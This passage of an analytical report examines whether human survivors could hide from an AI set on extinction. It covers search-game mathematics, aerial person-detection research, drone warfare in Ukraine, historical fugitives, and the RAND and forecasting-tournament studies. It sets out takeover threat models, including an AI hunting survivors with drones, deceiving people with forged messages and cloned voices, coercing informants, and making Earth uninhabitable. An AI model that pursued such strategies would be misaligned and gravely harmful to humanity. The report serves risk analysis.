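| Too few analysts | Photographs of Vietnam | Almost entirely | Current software |
| Too few sensors | Central Africa | Yes, if the AI controlled enough factories | Drone production in Ukraine; control by an AI is conjecture |
| Gaps in time | Camps in Laos and Cambodia | Mostly, except in bad weather | Continuous watch over small areas such as Gaza |
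| Slow response | Bombers flying from Guam | Mostly | Armed drones in Ukraine |
| False alarms | The people sniffer | Partly | Current detectors do poorly; improvement is conjecture |
| Foliage | Forests of Southeast Asia | Mostly | Small trials with thermal cameras |
| Earth and rock | Cu Chi, Gaza, the Shahikot Valley | Only in part | Physics |
| Legal and political restraint | Pakistan, Cambodia, Sudan | The AI's aim would remove it | Follows from the assumption that it wants everyone dead |

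Software has already removed most of the shortage of analysts. Tidwell's interpreters could not keep up with their photographs, and in section 3's example one of them needed 200 working days to search 2,000 km² of forest. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), a study of small search drones, reports that a desktop computer takes about 15 milliseconds to run a standard person detector on one small image. At 30 cm per pixel, photographs of that forest would divide into about 54,000 such images, which the computer could search in 14 minutes, although it would miss many people, as the tests later in this section show.

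Past searchers also held back by choice, for example by stopping at a border or sparing hostages. An AI trying to kill everyone would have no moral or legal reason to show such restraint, but it might have practical reasons for it, such as protecting power stations it needed or concealing its intentions until it was ready.

Several famous escapes are therefore weak evidence that people could hide from a far more capable AI. The leaders of COSVN survived the B-52 raids because they had hours of warning and could retreat across a border. Bin Laden walked out of Tora Bora on unguarded paths. A searcher with plenty of fast armed drones and no regard for borders might have caught them even with the sensors of the day. The most relevant cases are those of people who hid under earth or rock.

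### A game of hide-and-seek

Mathematicians have a simple model of a clever hider and a clever searcher. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces it to a 1963 paper. The hider chooses one of n places. The searcher looks in one place at a time, and each look in the right place finds the hider with probability q, regardless of earlier looks. Suppose all the places are equally good and the searcher can make k looks a day.

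The hider's best strategy is to choose at random, so that each place has a chance of 1/n. A single look then succeeds with chance q/n, wherever the searcher directs it. If the searcher spends the day's looks on k different places, the chance of success that day is

kq/n

Looking twice in the same place lowers the total chance of finding the hider, because the second look adds nothing if the first succeeds. No searcher, however clever, can do better than looking once in each of k places, since the hider is equally likely to be in any place. The searcher can guarantee itself that same chance, wherever the hider is, by choosing its k places at random.

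With 10,000 places (n), 100 looks a day and a 50% chance that a look in the right place finds the hider (q = 0.5), a hider who moves to a new random place every night has a 0.5% chance of being found each day and a 16% chance of lasting a year. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson and Lin, 2023) gives the average search length as n/q for a hider free to move after each failed look, which here is about 20,000 looks, or 200 days. Staying put is worse because the searcher can work through the places in turn. Lidbetter's formula for that case, n/q − (n − 1)/2, gives about 15,000 looks, or 150 days, and the chance of lasting a year drops to about 8%. The game ignores the tracks and noise that moving produces, which gave away many real fugitives.

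If the searcher had 100 times as many looks, it could check every place every day. Someone whose hiding place works only half the time would then have a 50% chance of being found each day and less than a 1% chance of lasting a week.

Underground, q might be 0.0001. With 10,000 looks a day, the searcher's daily chance is still only 0.01%, and the hider has a 96% chance of staying hidden for a year. The formula depends only on the product of k and q, so a hundredfold rise in looks exactly cancels a hundredfold fall in q.

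Intelligence matters more when hiders choose predictably. Lidbetter gives the searcher's best reply to a known pattern of hiding. For each place, the searcher multiplies the current probability that the hider is there by the chance of detection and divides by the time a look takes. The searcher looks where the result is highest, then updates the probabilities. If half of all hiders choose among the 100 places nearest to water, a searcher who starts with those has a 25% chance of finding a given hider on the first day, 50 times better than before. *A Random Walk Perspective on Hide-and-Seek Games* (2018) reaches a similar result for networks, where a searcher gains if hiders favour well-connected sites.

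Past fugitives hid in predictable places. Saddam Hussein returned to a farm he had used in 1959, and by Dam's account Mullah Omar settled in his father's home district. Rudolph and Phillips hid in country they had known for years.

Even a carefully chosen hiding place can be predictable. Banzal, Cortés and Martínez (2026), in *Visibility in Polygonal Environments with Holes*, describe a method for finding the point on a map that is visible from the smallest area, and test it on simulated mountaineers hiding from a drone. A searcher with the same map could compute the same points. Clarkson and Lin prove that even when some hiding places are better than others, the hider's best strategy gives every place some chance of being chosen, as long as each carries some risk of detection. Few frightened people would follow that strategy, because it sometimes means picking a bad hiding place.

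A searcher can also make a hider reveal himself. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, had a robot play hide-and-seek against a simulated human who followed one of several routes. The robot knew the possible routes but not which one the hider was on. It drove him towards points where the routes diverged, so that his next step showed which one he was following, and caught him sooner than by exploring at random or chasing him on sight. The experiment covered only four simulated layouts, and the hider never changed strategy during a game. Israeli pressure on Sinwar worked similarly but more crudely, by forcing him to move.

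Hiders can gain from watching the searcher. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026) studies a hider who sees the first part of the searcher's route and may then move what he has hidden once. Seeing the route helps him less if moving carries a large penalty, if the information comes late or if the searcher expects the move. COSVN's staff had this kind of information about the bombers, from trawlers and radar. People hiding from an AI might have no similar way to learn where its aircraft were going.

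### When another look does not help

The game assumes that each look is independent of the others, as does section 1's calculation for two successive searches. *Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders at sea, makes the same assumption but notes that successive looks may be correlated in practice. Wettergren and Baylog (2010), in *Modeling sequential searches with ancillary target dependencies*, worked out how such correlation changes a search's chance of success.

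A value of 0.5 for q might mean that each look at any place has an even chance of success, in which case ten looks miss only one hider in 1,024. It might also mean that the sensor can see into half the places and not the other half. Ten looks then find everyone in the first half and no one in the second, and ten thousand looks would find no one else.

Most searches probably fall somewhere in between. If 1% of hiding places block the sensor completely and the rest give it an even chance of finding someone on each look, about 1.1% of hiders remain after ten looks. Nine in ten of those are in the blocked places, because the search has found almost everyone else.

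A more capable searcher would do better to look in different ways than to repeat the same look. A second camera angle can show what is under a ledge, a night flight can detect warmth that the afternoon sun masked, and radar can penetrate cloud. A new look helps only if it can detect something the earlier ones could not. *Multi-Agent Search for a Moving and Camouflaging Target* (2023) presents a method for planning such searches that allows the chance of detection per look to be zero where a sensor is ineffective.

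### What automated detectors find now

The best public evidence on how well software finds people from the air comes from search and rescue. Armies may have better systems that they have not described publicly. The search and rescue tests are also mostly easier than finding people who are hiding, because lost hikers want to be found.

Venkat and Anjali trained a standard detector on photographs from mountain search exercises, set it to produce 0.5 false alarms per picture, and tested it at 15 places it had not seen. It found 45% of the people, with 0.87 false alarms per picture. A larger program that re-examined the 16 most suspicious spots in each picture found 54%, with 0.64 false alarms per picture. At two pictures a second, that would be about 77 false detections a minute, though many of them might come from the same rock.

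The researchers also filmed volunteers from a drone. The detector ranked a person walking in red on pale gravel, 117 m below, among its 16 most suspicious spots in up to 92% of pictures. When a person in ordinary earth-coloured clothes kept still, that fell to between 0 and 7.5% from 60 m or higher. A bright vest raised it to as much as 100% at 90 m. These clips come from one site and show only one or two people. The researchers' company paid for the work, but they did report that their own small detector did worse than the standard one.

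Results from real searches are poorer still. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector over 18,759 pictures from the 2023 search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker. On a standard test set, the detector had found 84% of people, and 79% of its detections were correct. In the real search it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes and rocks as people. Other software looked for unusual objects in pictures that police had taken from about 300 m above a forest, and fewer than 3.5% of its detections were correct.

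Ordinary cameras fail almost completely in darkness. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a study by two high-school students, dimmed daylight pictures to about 4.5% of their original light, roughly the level of dusk, and three detectors of different designs found nobody in them. In 300 real night pictures from drones, 2 of 759 people were detected. *AegisBench* also notes that an operator cannot tell a picture in which the software has missed someone from a picture of empty ground. Training on darker pictures helped with the dimmed pictures but not with the real ones. A heat camera would avoid much of this problem.

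Heat cameras have also had some success against foliage. In experiments that Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber published in 2021, a small drone found 38 of 42 hidden people on its planned routes, with one false alarm. Venkat and Anjali call this the strongest result for people under forest canopy. The drone photographed the ground from many points along its path, and a computer lined the pictures up on the forest floor and combined them. A warm body on the ground stood out because it appeared in the same position every time, while the leaves, which were nearer the camera, shifted from picture to picture and blurred away.

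This partly supports Wills's 2006 objection that forecasts based on Afghanistan assumed sensors would not improve. But the drone flew at walking pace about 35 m up and needed eight flights to cover about 6 hectares, and the hidden people kept still. At that rate, searching the forest where helicopters looked for Rudolph would take about 270,000 flights. No police force has enough drones for that, but a searcher with enough factories could build them.

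Satellites cover far more ground, but in far less detail. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd Detection Using Very-Fine-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, trained software on more than 120,000 people in Chinese satellite pictures. Each pixel was about 30 cm across, so a person was a blur of about 3 by 3 pixels. About 73% of the software's detections were correct, and it found about 60% of the people, judging by its overall score. To avoid marking street lamps as people, the researchers had to compare pictures from different dates themselves.

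The test also excluded every image tile without people in it, so it doesn't measure false alarms over empty country. Most search pictures contain no people, as in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), a field trial with drones. On the Chinese tiles, the software made roughly 1,300 false detections per km². If wilderness produced a hundredth as many per km², a search of 1,000 km² would yield 13,000.

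Repeated checks can reduce that number quickly. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives a formula for updating the probability that a target is present after several looks. Section 1's sensor flags 80% of real targets and 2% of other objects. Each time it flags a spot, the odds that a target is there rise by a factor of 40, and each look without a flag cuts them to about a fifth. If the odds start at one in a million, five flags in a row raise the probability to 99%.

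This again depends on the errors being independent. A rock shaped like a crouching man will look like one every time it is seen from the same angle. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a related problem in systems that screen whole populations. Events that affect many people at once, such as mass gatherings, cause more false alerts than a calculation that assumes independent events would predict. After an attack by an AI, many people might flee, light fires and abandon their homes, so a searcher's idea of normal behaviour would be out of date.

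How much a far more capable AI could improve on these detectors depends on why they fail. Sometimes the picture shows the difference between a shoulder and a stone but the software misses it, and better software could correct that. In other cases the person is a few grey pixels on grey ground, and the picture doesn't contain enough information to distinguish them, so only a nearer camera or a different sensor can help.

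### What drones did to concealment in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested concealment against far more aircraft than any earlier conflict. Both armies watch the roughly 1,200 km front with cheap drones that carry ordinary and thermal cameras. Ukraine said it had built more than two million drones in 2024. Pilots watching through the cameras use many of these drones both to find targets and to attack them, so the delay between the two that saved people in Vietnam has shrunk to minutes.

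By 2025 soldiers and vehicles in the open were in serious danger 10 to 15 km behind the front line. Ukrainian member of parliament Roman Kostenko estimated early that year that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Infantry who had once advanced in larger units with armoured vehicles now often moved on foot in twos and threes. Crews hung nets over supply roads. Some soldiers wore cloaks that blocked their body heat, but the cloaks warmed up over time, and a cold one could show on a thermal camera as a dark patch against warm ground.

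Staying underground still protected people. Many soldiers remained in dugouts for weeks or months because walking out was more dangerous than staying. One Ukrainian medic, Serhii Tyshchenko, reportedly spent 471 days at his position, with drones bringing supplies. In March 2025, Russian soldiers walked about 15 km through a disused gas pipeline to come out behind Ukrainian lines near the town of Sudzha. Ukraine's military said it detected and attacked them as they emerged. That autumn, Russian troops used fog to enter the city of Pokrovsk, because fog grounds or blinds many small drones.

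Cheap drones have made it very dangerous to be seen in the war, and have removed much of the safety that distance and darkness used to give. But after both armies had spent heavily for years to find each other, men could still live within a few kilometres of enemy pilots if they had a roof of earth and somebody to bring them food.

The front in Ukraine differs from a worldwide hunt. Soldiers there have to hold ground, which exposes them, but they also have radio jammers and comrades who shoot down drones. The search is also unusually dense. A strip 30 km wide along the whole front covers 36,000 km², and the Earth's ice-free land is about 3,600 times larger, at roughly 130 million km². A far more capable AI might eventually build enough machines to watch all of it that closely, but nothing in Ukraine shows that it could do so quickly.

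### Earth, rock and the need for air

A sensor can only use a signal that reaches it. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat. If that heat spreads through uniform soil from a depth d, the extra flow through the surface directly above is

F = Q/(2πd²)

where Q is the person's heat output. At 5 m it is about 0.6 watts per square metre, enough to warm the surface by less than a tenth of a degree. Damp soil, stones and shade cause differences of several degrees. Combining thousands of pictures would remove the camera's own random errors, but not real differences between one patch of soil and another. The heat would also take a year or so to reach the surface. No amount of intelligence in the analyst changes these figures.

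The openings are the weak point of an underground hideout, as they were at Cu Chi. People underground need air, and in a sealed room of 50 m³ one person would raise the carbon dioxide to 3% in about three days unless something removed it. American soldiers exploited the tunnels' need for openings when they blew smoke into them. A more capable searcher could look for openings far more patiently, but a hider with a small, well-placed opening that nobody passes through would still be very hard to find.

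An AI that controlled machines could also search from the side or from the ground. The rock ledges that hid al-Qaeda's fighters at Anaconda were open at the side, where a small drone could look in. Instruments on the ground can detect tunnels. Israel finished an underground barrier with sensors along the Gaza border in 2021 to stop tunnels crossing it, and in 2022 physicists at the University of Birmingham reported detecting a tunnel about a metre down from tiny changes in gravity. Both methods need equipment close to the tunnel. Using them across whole countries is conjecture, and would require either a cue about where to look or an immense number of machines.

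### Informants and intercepted messages

In most of the successful hunts, people supplied the decisive information by naming a courier, a house or a relative. An AI at war with all humans might lose this source, because informers usually expect to live and enjoy their reward. The United States could credibly promise $25 million for Saddam Hussein, and guerrillas in Malaya informed on their friends because earlier defectors had been treated well. Someone who knows that the AI intends to kill everyone has no reason to accept its money.

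But people do not always know, and fear can make them cooperate anyway. In Berlin during the Second World War, the Gestapo recruited Jews to hunt for other Jews in hiding. Stella Goldschlag, the best known, agreed after the Gestapo tortured her and promised not to deport her parents. She kept working for the Gestapo even after it deported them. Of some 7,000 Jews who hid in Berlin, about 1,700 survived. An AI could make similar threats and bargains, including false promises to spare a town or a child.

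An AI that used deception would not need a willing informer. In 1901 American officers in the Philippines captured Emilio Aguinaldo by catching one of his couriers, forging letters from one of his commanders and sending Filipino scouts disguised as reinforcements. Current software can imitate a voice from a short recording and write a convincing letter. Loudspeaker appeals like those that coaxed out guerrillas in Malaya and Kony's followers in central Africa could use a relative's voice without the relative's help. It is conjecture whether a far more capable AI could deceive people much more effectively than the best human impostors, but it could certainly try to deceive many more people at once.

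Hiders would learn to distrust messages. Hiroo Onoda ignored appeals from his own family for years because he thought they were American tricks. People who distrusted every message would be harder to lure out, but they would also ignore genuine warnings and offers of help.

Reading messages at scale is closer to what software can do today. The troops in Operation Cedar Falls captured about half a million pages. Software could read them within a day, while one person spending two minutes on each page would need about eight years. An AI with access to telephone records, photographs and online accounts could also map family ties and friendships far faster than the Army officers in Tikrit, who charted about 300 names. This would help it guess where fugitives had gone, since they tend to go to places and people they know.

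It is uncertain how much access the AI would have to records and messages. Records made before an attack would go out of date as people moved, and a war might destroy the networks that carry new messages. Some ties between people are never recorded. An AI reading every message in Afghanistan would probably have learned nothing from the homes where, according to Dam, Mullah Omar hid, but it could have learned a great deal from his messenger if the man carried a working phone.

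## Whether survivors of an AI attack would be like the fugitives

Mullah Omar could live without a working phone because, by Dam's account, a taxi driver's family fed him. The family could do that because the farms and shops of Zabul were still running. An AI trying to kill everyone would also attack the driver, the shopkeepers and the farmers. Survivors of the first attack would therefore be in a different position from any of the fugitives. The AI might also be able to kill them without finding them.

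### Why some researchers expect survivors

Michael Vermeer's team at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published its study in May 2025. The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. They did not consider whether it would want to.

Vermeer concluded in Scientific American that people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons, because they live in too many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people. The team thought a deadlier attack with disease was possible, but expected some communities to isolate themselves, so the AI would have to take further action to reach them. Extreme heating was the exception because it could leave nowhere habitable,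 but an AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort from governments to cause it.

The study concluded that extinction was not plausible unless somebody deliberately sought it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a news summary that quotes the study. An AI would also need to control important physical systems, be able to deceive or persuade people, and keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement is a serious obstacle today, because if enough people died, the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. A far more capable AI with enough machines of its own might not have this problem, but it would still have to deal with the isolated communities.

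Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because people are dispersed and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to describe an additional mechanism that would kill all the survivors, such as hunting them down or making the planet uninhabitable.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. About half were experts in the relevant subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar summarised their reasoning with the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute. Teams that doubted an AI could kill everyone argued that the logistics would be extremely hard. They also thought that killing millions of people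 in very remote places, such as the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and the roughly ten thousand members of tribes that avoid outside contact, would take a lot of resources and gain the AI little. One team compared these people to raccoons, which humans don't exterminate because raccoons are no threat.

Few of these people are hiding. A herder in the Sahara lives in the open with tents, animals and a well, and a searcher with enough aircraft could find him easily. He is safe only as long as nobody wants to kill him. The fugitives, by contrast, are evidence that people can escape someone who wants to kill them.

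The forecasts show how much the participants counted on some people surviving. The table gives their median estimates for 2100, as Hadshar reports them, where extinction means fewer than 5,000 people left.

| Forecasters | Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Extinction | Extinction as a share of these catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
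| Experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | Disease | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

The superforecasters apparently thought a catastrophe caused by AI was about ten times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by nuclear weapons. The possibility that an AI would hunt the survivors may explain part of that gap. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without wanting everyone dead, so the 18% is not their estimate of how often an AI trying to kill everyone would succeed. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough guide, and the figures for disease come from a separate survey after the tournament.

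Some of their optimism probably came from doubt that powerful AI would arrive in time to cause extinction by 2100, rather than from any expectation of survivors. During the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had given a median chance of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, their median was 1%, on the assumption that, by 2070, AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the world just as profoundly.

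These forecasts are also old, since the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, those questions covered topics such as renewable energy, carbon capture and AI benchmarks. Neither group has a record of predicting whether anyone would survive an attack by an AI.

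Higher figures in the news often cover more than extinction. Some people who give a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20%, and he calls all such numbers wild guesses.

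### What the fugitives had that survivors would lack

Most of the fugitives lived off a society that was still functioning. Eric Rudolph ate from shop bins and farm silos, and two brothers ran bin Laden's household. Help mattered even more to people who hid with families. Historians estimate that about 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands during the German occupation and about 16,000 of them survived, nearly all because other households took them in.

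Survivors of an AI attack could live for a while on food the dead had left behind. A million people would need about 200,000 tonnes of grain a year, a tiny fraction of what the world stores. But grain spoils, and a searcher could watch the silos. Over 25 years a group of 50 would eat about 250 tonnes, so it would eventually have to farm, and fields reveal where people are, as section 3 described. In cold places the group would also need fires for much of the year.

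Remote places often depend on outside supplies. About a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica, and ships and aircraft bring nearly everything they eat. A submarine that carries nuclear missiles may be the best hiding place anyone has built, but it has food for only a few months.

Survivors would also have no crowd to hide in. If most people died, much of the world would be like the emptied part of Rafah, where fighters could not leave their tunnels without being seen.

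In other ways survivors would be better off than the fugitives. They would have no organisation to run and no attacks to carry out, so they would not need a courier like the one who led the CIA to bin Laden. There would be far more of them, spread over every continent, and an AI trying to cause extinction would have to deal with them all. Their neighbours would also have less reason to inform on them (see section 7).

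### Hiding for generations

A fugitive only has to outlast the hunt or live out his own life, but survivors would have to raise children who could raise children in turn. Few hunted people have tried to do this without outside help, and those who did had very different experiences.

The Yahi were a small Native American people in northern California. Settlers massacred most of them in the 1860s and early 1870s, and perhaps a dozen survivors went into hiding in the steep canyons near their old villages. They kept their fires small, walked on rocks to avoid leaving footprints and stayed hidden for about forty years. When surveyors stumbled on their camp in 1908, four people were left. Three years later the last of them, whom anthropologists called Ishi, walked out near the town of Oroville, alone and starving. He died of tuberculosis in 1916. Although the Yahi had stayed hidden for decades,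 there were too few of them to survive as a people.

The Lykovs, a family from a strict Russian religious minority, fled into the Siberian forest in 1936 after a communist patrol shot the father's brother. They settled more than 200 km from the nearest village and grew potatoes and rye. Two of their four children were born there. In 1961 snow fell in June and killed the crops, and the mother starved to death so that the children could eat. In 1978 a helicopter crew looking for somewhere to land geologists saw the family's garden. The children were by then in their thirties, forties and fifties, and none ever had children.

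The group on Pitcairn, a Pacific island of less than 5 km², did grow. In January 1790 nine mutineers from the British naval ship *Bounty* settled there with about 19 Polynesians, most of them women. The mutineers burned the ship. Charts of the time put the island more than 300 km from its true position, and a frigate the navy sent to catch the mutineers never found it. When an American sealing ship came across the island in 1808, only one mutineer was alive, mainly because the men had killed one another. But there were about 20 children, and by 1856 nearly 200 people lived there.

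Pitcairn's settlers had good soil, a warm climate and at least a dozen women. The British had no aircraft, which could have found the settlers' houses and gardens in minutes. These cases suggest that a few dozen people can start a growing population if they can farm openly, but that hiding forces them to live in ways that make growth difficult. Three cases can't establish that, and groups that failed unnoticed left no record.

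Estimates of the smallest population that can last range from about a hundred people to many thousands. A group of a hundred would have to choose their partners carefully to limit inbreeding. Vermeer thought a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A single bad harvest or outbreak of disease can also destroy a small group, and a couple with four children has a one-in-eight chance of having all boys or all girls. The RAND study warned that even a viable surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster.

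How the survivors are distributed therefore matters. The 800,000 people left by a disease that killed 99.99% would average one per town of 10,000. To have children, they would have to find each other by travelling or sending messages. Small groups are easier to hide, but they would need to meet other groups to find partners, and every meeting would risk exposing them all.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. The Yahi had no realistic future as a people after 1908, but Ishi lived for another eight years. Under the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people, Pitcairn's settlers would have counted as extinct if they had been the only people on Earth, even though their population was growing.

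### How many groups would have to escape

Large numbers can make up for a poor chance of escape. Suppose 1,000 groups go into hiding, each has a 1% chance of escaping the search, and what happens to one has no effect on the others. The chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.99^1000 = 0.99996

About ten groups would escape on average. This calculation is probably the best argument that some people would survive, because it holds even if hiding nearly always fails.

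But ten groups of 50 members would be only 500 people. To expect 5,000 survivors at the same odds, we would need 10,000 groups, or half a million people, in hiding at the start. That is about one in 16,000 people now alive, which does not seem impossible.

The 1% also has to cover the entire search, however long it lasts. Sienicki and Sienicki note that avoiding extinction for a set period is different from avoiding it forever. The table shows how many of 1,000 groups would remain on average if every group had the same chance of surviving each year.

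| Chance of lasting each year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 349 | 0.03 | Practically none |
| 95% | 599 | 6 | 0.0002 |
| 99% | 904 | 366 | 49 |
| 99.9% | 990 | 905 | 741 |

If each group had a 90% chance of surviving each year, about a third of the groups would last a decade, longer than most of the fugitives in this report stayed free. But the chance that any group would last a century would be only about 3%.

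The table ignores births. A group that grows can split, and the fastest-growing human populations have increased by 3 to 4% a year. At 3% growth, the number of groups would hold steady if each had a 97% chance of lasting the year. With a 98% chance, 1,000 groups would become about 2,500 in a century, but with a 90% chance they would still die out. A 97% chance of lasting the year means a daily chance of destruction of about one in 12,000, from hunger and disease as well as the searcher. Growing at 3% a year is also hard for people in hiding, as the Lykovs and the Yahi found.

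The table also assumes that all groups are equally well hidden, which may make the survivors' prospects look worse than they are. Suppose ten of the 1,000 groups have unusually good hiding places and a 99.9% chance of surviving each year, while the other 990 have a 90% chance. The average chance in the first year is still about 90%. But after a century about nine groups would remain, almost certainly all from the ten. The outcome would depend on how good the best hiding places were, how long people could live in them and whether anyone happened to be there.

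### One method that works everywhere

All of this assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A 1% chance of escape for each group could mean that one group in a hundred gets away whatever happens. It could also mean a 1% chance that the AI's search method has a flaw that lets every group escape, and a 99% chance that the AI finds them all. In the first case at least one of 1,000 groups almost certainly survives, and in the second the chance that anyone survives is only 1%.

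The truth probably lies in between. Let c be the chance that the AI has a method that defeats every hiding place, and suppose that otherwise each of n groups escapes independently with chance p. The chance that at least one group escapes is

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

If c is 50%, p is 1% and n is 1,000, the result is just under 50%. Raising n to a million makes almost no difference, because more groups do not help against a method that works on all of them. The argument from large numbers therefore depends on showing that c is low.

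People everywhere need air, water, food and warmth, which is a reason to fear a high c. An AI could also learn faster than its victims. If one of its drones learned to recognise a certain kind of shelter, every other drone could use the same software within hours, while people in one shelter would have no safe way to warn those in the next. In Afghanistan in 2001, Taliban units that had not yet come under air attack repeated mistakes that other units had already suffered for, even though they had radios.

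Differences between hiding places suggest a lower c. The camera method in Section 7 found most of the people under a forest canopy, but it would not find anyone in a mine. An instrument that detects shallow tunnels from the ground would not find people on a boat. A thousand groups in similar forest camps may therefore be worth little more than one, while ten groups in very different places could be worth nearly ten. For the same reason, a combination of methods is more dangerous than any one of them. The RAND study acknowledged that a capable attacker might well use several together, for example by following one attack with another on the survivors. Drones could hunt people whose isolation had protected them from a disease.

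### Killing people without finding them

Some attacks do not require finding anyone, as the B-52 raids on Cu Chi showed. An attacker who could destroy every possible hiding place would not need to search. RAND's findings on nuclear weapons suggest that destroying them all with explosives alone would be very hard, since there are too few warheads to cover all inhabited land.

An AI might instead change the conditions that people need to live. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, calls AI "prepotent" if it would transform the whole Earth in a way nobody could stop. It argues that most such transformations would kill us, because human survival depends on many physical, chemical and biological conditions at once. Even if each condition is unlikely to fail, the chance that at least one fails is much higher. With 20 conditions, each with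 an independent 10% chance of failing, it is 88%.

This argument has the same form as the many-groups argument, but it counts against the survivors. It also depends on independence, and an AI that kept the temperature within human limits for the sake of its own equipment might well keep other conditions stable too. *ARCHES* also raises the possibility that enough research into preserving human life could keep the Earth survivable under an AI's control. Still, the failure of a single condition would be enough to kill even people whom no sensor could detect. A deep tunnel hides body heat, but the people in it still breathe outside air and eat food from the surface.

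AISafety.info, in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, expects that people in remote places would die as a side effect of an AI's industrial growth, even if the AI had no interest in killing them. An AI that controlled the world could expand its industry much faster than humans have, until it covered the land with power stations and factories or scorched it with waste heat. Eventually it might take the planet apart for raw materials.

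By a rough estimate, waste heat could become a serious problem within decades if an AI's industry grew fast enough. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the AI's industry started at 20 terawatts and kept doubling its energy use, drawing on sources such as nuclear fusion, its waste heat would match that sunlight after about 13 doublings. The Earth would then have to get rid of twice as much heat, and its surface would warm by roughly 50°C. This would take more than three centuries at one doubling every 25 years, but only about 25 years at one every two years.

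An AI might not build so much on Earth. Machines work less well in great heat, and some forecasters in the tournament thought an AI would look for resources in space instead. The argument also assumes that the AI wants to grow without limit, faces no rival and does not care about people. AISafety.info lists several ways people could survive, such as never building a superintelligence, stopping its takeover partway, or making a deal that leads it to care about us a little. If the argument's assumptions hold, the fourth premise is false, because hiding cannot protect anyone on a planet that has become too hot to live on.

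### Whether an AI would bother

Critics of the RAND study object that it addressed the wrong question, because an AI would not need to kill everyone to win. In May 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. Once an AI had the same kind of control, the critics argue, it could kill the rest by any means and take as long as it wanted. Most people would be living at home under its rule, not hiding. The Germans used the Netherlands' thorough population records to find Jews, many of whom had not yet gone into hiding.

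Unlimited time helps the searcher only if it keeps looking. The United States and Uganda stopped hunting Joseph Kony when he no longer seemed worth the money, and the FBI cut back the search for Rudolph after two years. The last few people are the hardest to find, and an AI would have other uses for its machines. But it might also have far more machines than it needed and no voters to answer to. Keeping drones on patrol over an empty continent for a century might take only a small share of its resources.

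An AI would probably have the most reason to kill people when it was least powerful. If it were only slightly more capable than human governments, they might bomb its data centres or build a rival AI. Killing large numbers of people could then make it safer, but it would have fewer machines to search for those who escaped. An AI powerful enough to search the whole Earth would have little to fear from villagers with hand tools, and its main reason to kill them might be that they were in the way.

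Even a little concern for people might lead an AI to spare them. One AI safety researcher argued in 2025 that sparing humans would delay an AI's expansion by less than a year, and would very likely use up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. He guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that on average about half of all people would die. He called his notes low-effort and very speculative. Others replied that a billionth of those resources would still be an enormous amount, and that an AI that cared only slightly about people might prefer to use it for something it valued more.

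Anyone who survived in this way would be alive because of the AI's choice rather than their hiding place. The same is true of the remote tribes and herders in the forecasters' argument. Evidence about fugitives is relevant only if the AI wants everyone dead, keeps looking, and either cannot or chooses not to make the Earth uninhabitable.

An AI that ignored a few scattered villages might not ignore them forever. AISafety.info qualifies the forecasters' argument, saying that remote people would pose no threat as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation. A village that stayed small and poor would be less likely to attract attention, but one bad winter could wipe it out. Towns, roads and grain stores would help protect people against bad winters, but an AI could see them from orbit.
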